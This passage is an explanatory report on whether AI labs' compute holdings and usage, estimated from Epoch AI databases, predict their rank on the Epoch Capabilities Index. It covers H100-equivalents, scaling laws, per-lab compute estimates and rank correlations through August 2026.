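# Does the amount of computing power a company holds predict its place at the AI frontier?

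## What do "compute holdings" and "position at the frontier" mean?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The most capable general-purpose models come from a small group of AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two groups only partly overlap, so it is worth asking how well a company's compute holdings predict its place at the frontier.

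Chip holdings make attractive evidence because outsiders can estimate the size of a large fleet from its buildings, power connection and cost, even when the owner keeps the number secret. These estimates have wide ranges, and what they measure depends on which compute is being counted.

### Owned, used and spent

Epoch AI's ownership database assigns each chip to the company that controls it, so chips that a lab rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the database because both run almost entirely on other companies' machines. OpenAI mainly uses those of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a company that rents out AI chips), and Anthropic mainly uses Amazon's and Google's.

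A separate database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), estimates how much compute each lab uses, whoever owns it. It includes the chips a lab rents and, for a lab inside a large company, excludes the parent's chips that are used for other work. Google DeepMind uses Google's chips, for example, but so do search, advertising and Google's cloud customers. A chip that Google owns can therefore be training a model for Anthropic, a rival of Google DeepMind.

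Compute owned and compute used are both speeds, in operations per second. Training compute is a total: the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into one model. Four factors connect a fleet to a training run:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. The H100, the Nvidia chip used as the field's standard for comparison, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference table from a chip research firm. If a lab puts 100,000 H100s on one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab with 200,000 H100s would reach the same total if it used half of them for customers and the rest for the same run, or if it put all of them on the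 run at 20% utilisation.

### The H100-equivalent

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI instead converts fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a fleet of one million H100e could in principle perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second.

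A chip often sits waiting for data, and then the size and speed of its memory matter more than how fast it does arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 does 8-bit arithmetic no faster than the H100, so it counts as one H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H200 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H100e unit also leaves out networking, although the largest models are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange results.

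These omissions matter most for inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A lab with newer chips may therefore be able to serve many more users than its H100e figure suggests.

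The unit also counts chips at full value when they are idle or still in crates. Epoch AI bases most of its ownership figures on chip vendors' revenue, and chips can take weeks or months to start running after delivery. For both databases, it runs simulations over the uncertain inputs and reports the median with a 90% range. It warns that its usage figures for Meta's lab and Google DeepMind are especially uncertain. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is clear, because part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips in the world, and an error there would move both companies' estimates in the same direction.

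### Why more compute should help

The basic argument rests on scaling laws, which let researchers predict a model's error from the size of its training run. A language model learns by guessing the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it guesses. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that, over many orders of magnitude, loss fell roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and twice the compute by about 3%. The difference in loss between two labs depends on the ratio of their training compute, so a lead of 100,000 chips matters much more over a small rival than over a large one. The law also assumes that the training method stays the same. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model did better for about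 the same compute. Loss is also only a proxy for what a model can do for its users, and no equally firm law connects the two.

Better recipes come from experiments, which also need chips. Researchers try an idea in a small training run, drop it if it fails, and repeat it at a larger size if it works. With more chips, they can run more experiments at once, and larger ones whose results are more likely to carry over to the final model. Better recipes improve compute efficiency, meaning they produce more capability from a given amount of training compute. A lab's R&D compute is the compute it uses for both experiments and training.

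Labs use inference during research as well as after it. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and more computation at that point often improves the answer. To train such a model, a lab has it attempt many problems, grades the attempts and reinforces whatever led to the good ones, so training includes inference. Labs also run existing models to write synthetic data, which is text or worked solutions that the next model learns from.

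Customers help pay for a lab's chips, but serving them also uses those chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models process and produce, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A lab with a popular product can therefore use a great deal of compute and still have too little for its researchers.

### How to measure a lab's position

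The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which can still compare models after any single benchmark has reached that point.

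The method comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when they are near its difficulty, but hardly separates models far above or below it. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results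 alone, without using compute, the name of the lab or the release date. Any correlation between compute and ECI would therefore not be a result of how the index is constructed.

The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Those differences can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that set records from 2023 to early 2025. A lab seven points behind is therefore six months behind at the current rate, but would have been fourteen months behind at the older one.

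DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, shows how much the result of such a conversion can vary. Its score is 139.7. The trend line passed that value in mid-November 2024, which puts R1 a little over two months behind. But the score's 90% interval runs from 137.3 to 140.8, so the lag could be anywhere from about six weeks to over four months. The lag is shorter when measured against actual releases instead of the trend line, because the first model to score at least as high, OpenAI's o1, came out only 34 days before R1.

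These intervals matter even more at the top. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5 with a range of 159.3 to 165.8, equivalent to more than five months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, November 2026) presents a new version of the index that treats every score as a spread of plausible values, which makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

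Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in one account and 169 in a later one, a difference equal to two and a half months on the trend. The change to a Bayesian method accounts for about one point in an average score. The new method cannot handle a perfect mark, so Epoch AI enters 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this step.

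The order of models is more reliable than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale to study AI prices, then removed the benchmarks whose problems may have leaked into training data. The ranking barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, where 1 means identical. But the distances changed enough to move the estimated annual change in prices by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main estimate of a 0.73-point fall. Converting ECI points into months relies on the distances between models.

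Some errors may favour particular labs. Epoch AI analysed its benchmark results and found a second pattern, besides general capability, that sets Claude models apart. A single number discards that pattern and may rate Claude too low. Lee's scores by subject are consistent with this. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Any such bias did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from setting a new record of 174 in November 2026. A single number may also rate open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, too high. Epoch AI cautions that there is some evidence that their developers tune them harder for benchmarks. If so, the scores understate how far these models trail.

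A lab that keeps its best models to itself will look weaker in public rankings than it is, because outsiders cannot score those models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Anthropic applied an ECI-style calculation to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but partly used internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

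A second measure, the Intelligence Index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, helps to catch quirks in the first. In mid-2026 it combined ten tests of economically useful tasks. Its points do not convert into ECI points because the scales differ, but the two rankings can be compared. Some of its results are also hard to interpret. When the firm tested Claude Fable 5, the system passed roughly 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's protective policies, so part of the result reflects the older model.

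### What "predict" can mean

People who say that compute predicts position may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed differs a good deal between them.

The most modest claim is that labs with a great deal of compute belong to the leading group and labs with little do not. This requires a cut-off for the leading group, such as having a best model within six months, or seven ECI points, of the frontier. Rough chip estimates can be good enough here, because when two labs' holdings differ by a large factor, even estimates with wide ranges show which lab has more.

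Identifying which lab ranks first is much harder. Every lab in the leading group already has enough compute to be there, and the differences between them may be no larger than the errors in the chip estimates and the scores. Similarly, height explains much about who becomes a professional basketball player, but much less about who is the best professional. First place also changes quickly, with thirteen models from three labs successively setting the highest ECI score between September 2024 and June 2026.

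A lab's compute and its rank can match at a single date even if the high rank came first, because a lab with a successful model earns more, raises more money and rents more compute. Today's compute therefore helps forecast who will lead only if it improves predictions of next year's ranking beyond those based on today's ranking alone. There is little data to test this. Epoch AI's usage database covered five American developers when it opened in the autumn of 2026, and with only five labs, a fairly close match between two rankings can easily be luck.

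## Who holds the chips, and how many reach the AI labs?

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for its own data centres. Estimates for the other four hyperscalers range from just under 3.5 million for Microsoft to just over 1 million for Oracle, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Epoch AI puts the five companies' combined share at 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

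| Owner | H100e owned, end of 2025 | Main users of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Google DeepMind, search and advertising, cloud customers |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Cloud customers, including OpenAI; Microsoft's own products |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Cloud customers, including Anthropic; Amazon's own businesses |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Systems that choose posts and adverts; Meta's AI lab |
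| Oracle | just over 1 million | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | Cloud customers, including Microsoft and OpenAI |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | xAI itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they rent their chips. xAI, now SpaceX's AI lab, SpaceXAI, was the only independent lab that owned most of its chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers. That share excludes chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

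The hyperscalers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from chip sellers' sales. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia suggest that, up to the end of 2024, about 21% of total data-centre revenue came from Microsoft, 11% from Meta and 8% each from Amazon and Google. With no new analyst figures for 2025, Epoch AI adjusted the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's to about 13%, for example, because an unchanged share would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during a building boom. Oracle's figure is less well supported than the rest because only Omdia had estimated its purchases, and only for 2024.

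Chips that a hyperscaler designs for itself need other methods. For TPUs, Epoch AI uses a cost model and a guess at the profit margin of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google. For Amazon's Trainium2, it inferred the total from a few large data centres until Amazon disclosed the figure. Epoch AI (2026) then cut its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, a reduction equivalent to some 700,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of everything Amazon now appears to own. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) also removed from its world total about a million H100e of Oracle's chips that it had counted twice.

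Google's first place survives errors of that size. The bottom of its range is 4.25 million H100e, still well above the estimate for Microsoft.

### How much the labs use

The leading labs use far fewer chips than these totals suggest. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculated that only about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. The five American labs with the most compute together used about 6 million. The rest went to smaller AI developers, open-weight models, and uses such as image generation, biology, robotics and advertising.

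The December 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the December 2024 figures come from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All are medians in millions of H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
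| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

For December 2023 there is an estimate only for OpenAI, of 103,000 H100e.

The amount of compute varies much less among the labs than among the owners. Google owned about five times as much as Oracle, whereas OpenAI used less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which rank second and third among the owners, also have AI labs. Epoch AI has no estimates for those labs but presumes that they use much less compute than the labs at Google and Meta.

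These figures count chips that are running and available to the lab, whether or not they are in use. Labs divide their compute differently between research and products. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, while most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training.

### From Google's fleet to Google DeepMind's

Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e is what remains of Google's fleet after two deductions, one for chips that were not yet running and one for chips that did other work:

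$$4.98 \text{ million owned} \times 0.69 \text{ running} \times 0.46 \text{ for DeepMind} \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

Almost a third of the fleet was not running because Google had added chips so quickly. Its fleet had grown from 1.36 million H100e to 4.98 million in a single year, so a large part of it had arrived in the last few months. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation, though there is little hard evidence on such delays. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Overheating held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months after delivery.

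DeepMind's 46% share is harder to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, though it is unclear whether it was counting chips, power or money. Part of each half counts as DeepMind's. The cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, and chips that Google rents to outsiders such as Anthropic. The other half runs DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, as well as search, advertising, maps and much else. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which average to 46%.

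Both of those percentages are guesses with some reasoning behind them. Google sells less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic, so serving Gemini to businesses probably took less than 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half. For the internal half, the best evidence is in Alphabet's accounts, which show that it spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on all its R&D. Since Google's own chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's, Alphabet's spending could plausibly have supported about 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research alone.

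SemiAnalysis estimates a higher share, about 40% of all Google's compute, for DeepMind's training and research. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement. If half of the compute served the cloud business, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and every other internal use. Yet Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a great many chips for similar systems.

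Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 32% to 67% for DeepMind's share. With a running fleet of 3.42 million H100e, that range alone puts DeepMind's compute anywhere from about 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e. DeepMind would match OpenAI's median at a share of 51%, only five percentage points above the central guess, so nobody outside the two companies can say with confidence which lab had more compute.

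The estimate for 2024 is even less certain. Google owned 1.36 million H100e, of which about 71% was running. DeepMind used perhaps 44% of the running capacity, or about 420,000 H100e. Alphabet had not disclosed the split between cloud and internal use for that year, and Epoch AI calls its range of 25% to 75% for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### Meta's feeds and Meta's lab

Meta has no cloud business, so its AI lab competes for chips mainly with the company's own recommender systems, which decide which posts and adverts each Facebook and Instagram user sees. These systems are large neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind language models, and Meta trains some of them on thousands of chips. More than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue depends on them, so Meta has good reason to give them plenty of compute.

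At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e in Nvidia chips and 0.46 million in chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. The calculation for its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, runs much like Google's:

$$2.31 \text{ million owned} \times 0.74 \text{ running} \times 0.52 \text{ for the lab} \approx 0.89 \text{ million}$$

Rented chips add about 90,000. The published total is 996,000, slightly more than the sum, because each number is the median of a separate simulated range and medians don't add up exactly.

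Meta has disclosed very little about the 52%. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes non-AI spending. In Epoch AI's example, AI takes 70% of the spending and the core business 51%, so recommenders might account for as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. In mid-2025 industry commentators on a podcast put the recommenders' share of Meta's chips at 50–60%, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Later in 2025 Meta hired heavily for the lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests the lab's share was rising. Epoch AI concedes that its resulting range, 33% to 80%, is "vibe-sy".

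The evidence on rented computing power is slightly stronger. By late 2025, Meta had signed rental deals worth around $7–8 billion a year, but most of the capacity was not yet available. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was then paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate of their contract.

For 2024, the calculation starts from 829,000 H100e owned, with 68% running and 45% of those at work for the lab, and ends at 248,000. Meta announced that it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models by the end of that year, which limits how low the figure could be.

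### OpenAI's power and a rival's memo

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has published its total capacity year by year, in gigawatts of electricity rather than numbers of chips. The total rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and reached an estimated 1.9 GW by December 2025.

Estimating compute from power requires knowing which chips are drawing it. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 H100e. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. This is why OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025 while its power only tripled.

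OpenAI's gigawatt figures most likely cover the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and everything else in the buildings, which would lower the end-2025 estimate to just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

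Anthropic has published no such series. The main evidence for its compute at the end of 2025 is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the two companies compared, Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of the power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly a quarter less compute per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. That mix gives an average of about 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. The total depends little on the exact mix, falling only from 1.3 to 1.11 million as Trainium2's share rises from 20% to 80%.

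Evidence from data centres provides some independent support. Amazon was running Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic, and a site in Mississippi with the equivalent of about 200,000 more probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also used a significant number of Nvidia chips and TPUs.

The gap between the two labs is wider in spending than in power. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, whereas its power at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. This is partly because the bill covers the whole year, while the power figures describe its last day. On these estimates, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold during 2025, faster than OpenAI's. If both fleets had grown at a steady rate, Anthropic's would have averaged about 63% of OpenAI's over the year, and Anthropic would have had to pay about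 a third less for the same amount of compute to bring its bill down to 42%. That is believable for a lab that relies heavily on Trainium and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and the discount could be smaller if much of the growth came late in the year. Differences in accounting may also play a part.

The power figure is probably the better guide to how much compute Anthropic had in December. At 42% of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e. The sites in Indiana and Mississippi would account for nearly all of that, leaving hardly any room for the chips it rented elsewhere. For the end of 2024, however, only spending data is available. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was then spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute, and divides this by $1.95 per H100e-hour to get 209,000 H100e.

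The two labs' totals also probably differ in whether they include the compute used to sell their models through other companies' clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, so its total includes that compute, which makes up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and its total probably leaves that compute out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

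SpaceXAI's figure has the narrowest range because most of its chips sit in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Their running capacity was about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, according to company statements and satellite images. Rented chips and smaller sites make up the rest. Epoch AI's documentation gives a total of 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in the announcement, with a range that reaches 787,000 in case another part of Colossus 2 was already running.

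### How firm the order is, and how old

If the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are treated as independent, their ranges imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. The chance that Anthropic had more than Meta's lab is only a little higher. By contrast, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Any test that ranks the labs by compute therefore has to allow for uncertainty about the order of at least two pairs of labs.

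December 2025 is still the latest date with estimates for all five labs. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had not updated the user figures in *Leading AI companies* since September. The December estimates are going out of date quickly, because the total compute of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e, more than half the compute of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

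The labs have also grown at different rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same quarter, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but roughly 300,000 of that is now rented to Anthropic.

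## Do labs with more compute rank higher?

At the end of 2025, the five largest American labs ranked in almost the same order by compute used as by capability. Eight months later, the two orders matched less closely. The compute a company owned was not a useful guide to its capability rank at either date. These results come from a simple comparison of compute estimates for December 2025 with the ECI scores Epoch AI had on record on 1 September 2026. For each date, a lab's score is that of its best model up to that date.

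| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 (o1) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| SpaceXAI | 130.8 (Grok-2) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |
| Meta | 129.0 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

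### Compute used and compute owned

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Calculating it involves squaring *d*, the difference between each lab's ranks in the two orderings.

| Lab | Rank by compute used, December 2025 | Rank by ECI, end of 2025 | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
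| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 2. For *n* labs, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The only mismatch is at the bottom, where Meta's lab used about 60% more compute than SpaceXAI but its model scored 14 points lower, a gap of about a year of progress at the recent rate. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the labs, so it would still be 0.9 if Meta had trailed by a single point.

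Of the five companies, Google owns the most compute, followed by Meta and then SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic tie for last because they own almost none. The correlation between this order and the same ECI ranking is −0.3. Adding Microsoft and Amazon, which own more chips than Meta, changes the correlation to −0.4, although each company's best model with an ECI score dated from December 2024. For the original five companies, the correlation with the August 2026 scores is −0.7.

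These numbers are negative mainly because two of the strongest labs rent their chips, so they don't mean that owning chips holds a lab back. Among Google, Meta and SpaceXAI alone, the correlation with the end-2025 scores is 0.5, but three companies are too few for that to mean much.

### Eight months later

By mid-August 2026, Anthropic had moved from third place to first, pushing OpenAI and Google down one place each. The squared differences between this ranking and the December 2025 compute ranking add up to 8, and the correlation falls to 0.6.

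This is the fairer test in one respect. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, so many of the chips it had in December arrived too late to help train the models it released that year, but could contribute to its 2026 models. But the labs kept adding compute at different rates after December, so the compute ranking may have been out of date by August.

The August table also compares some labs' largest models with a mid-sized model from Google. Apart from one small open-weight model, every ECI-scored model that Google released between March and mid-August 2026 belongs to its Flash family, which it designs for speed and low cost. Google had expected to release its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but had still not released it in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

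The correlation weakened because Anthropic rose past two labs that probably had more compute, not because Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed. If the model had come out on time and taken first place, OpenAI would have dropped to third, and the correlation would still have been 0.6.

### How much five labs can show

Five labs can be ranked in 120 different orders. If compute had nothing to do with capability, each order would be equally likely. Only five of them, the exact match and the four that swap one pair of neighbours, give a correlation of 0.9 or more. Chance alone would therefore produce a result as strong as the one for the end of 2025 about 4% of the time. It would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17% of the time (21 of the 120 orders), so the August result is weak evidence by itself. The 4% figure also makes the earlier result look somewhat stronger than it is, because anyone who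 tries several dates and measures has several chances of finding a close match.

The overlapping ranges in Epoch AI's compute estimates add to the uncertainty. If Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, the end-2025 correlation would be 0.8. If Meta's lab had more than Anthropic, it would be 0.7, and if both were true, it would be 0.6. The true correlation could also be higher than estimated. Meta's range extends just below the estimate for SpaceXAI, and if Meta's lab was fifth, the two rankings would agree perfectly.

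The capability scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.2 Pro's 90% range was 153.0 to 157.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 151.3 to 155.1, so Google may have had the better model at the end of 2025. In August, the ranges for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlapped almost completely, and their central scores were less than one point apart. Putting OpenAI first in August would raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8, so much of the correlation's apparent decline since December depends on a difference that the index can't reliably detect.

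Refitting the index has so far not changed the order at the top. In newer scores from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page comparing that model with its rivals, OpenAI's December 2025 model scores 157, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152. Second and third place are now one point apart, down from three.

The choice of labs also matters. Epoch AI estimated compute for these five because they are among the world's largest users of it, so the sample contains no lab with little compute and a strong model. China had several such labs by mid-August 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, slightly above SpaceXAI's best. DeepSeek was level with Meta at 155.2.

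There are no comparable compute estimates for these three labs, but each very probably used less than SpaceXAI. If they are tied for last in compute, the correlation across all eight labs is 0.7 at the end of 2025 and 0.4 in August 2026. Including them makes the sample larger but weakens the correlation.

The looser test is whether the labs with the most compute are in the leading group, meaning within seven ECI points of the best model. At the end of 2025 that group was OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs with the highest compute estimates. By August it also included SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta narrowly missed the cut-off, despite having more compute than at least two labs in the group.

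### How far behind each lab has been

A ranking at one date can depend on which labs released a model that month. A lab's lag behind the frontier grows by a month every month until its next major release, then drops. The first two columns below give the smallest and largest lags for each of eight labs between spring 2024 and February 2026, using the ECI scores of the time and a frontier that rose by about 15 points a year. The last column uses the newer scores and the trend of 14 points a year. All figures are in months behind the trend line, and a negative number means the lab was ahead of it.

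| Lab | Smallest lag | Largest lag | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) | 7.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) | 6.8 |
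| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) | 18.6 |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 7.9 |

In May 2024, a single release took Google DeepMind from seven months behind, its largest lag, to slightly ahead, its best position. Anthropic made a similar jump in February 2025. These one-month swings are larger than most of the differences between the leading labs.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two labs with the most compute, were the only two to get ahead of the trend line in the period to February 2026. The pattern is less clear among the other labs. SpaceXAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 but came closer to the frontier. Meta never got as close as DeepSeek, Alibaba or even Mistral, a much smaller French lab.

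These positions can also change quickly. Meta's lag fell from 19.5 months in February 2026 to about eight in August, after the company released the first of its Muse Spark models in April. Judging Meta's chips by its models would therefore have led to very different conclusions in February and August.

### How long a lead lasts

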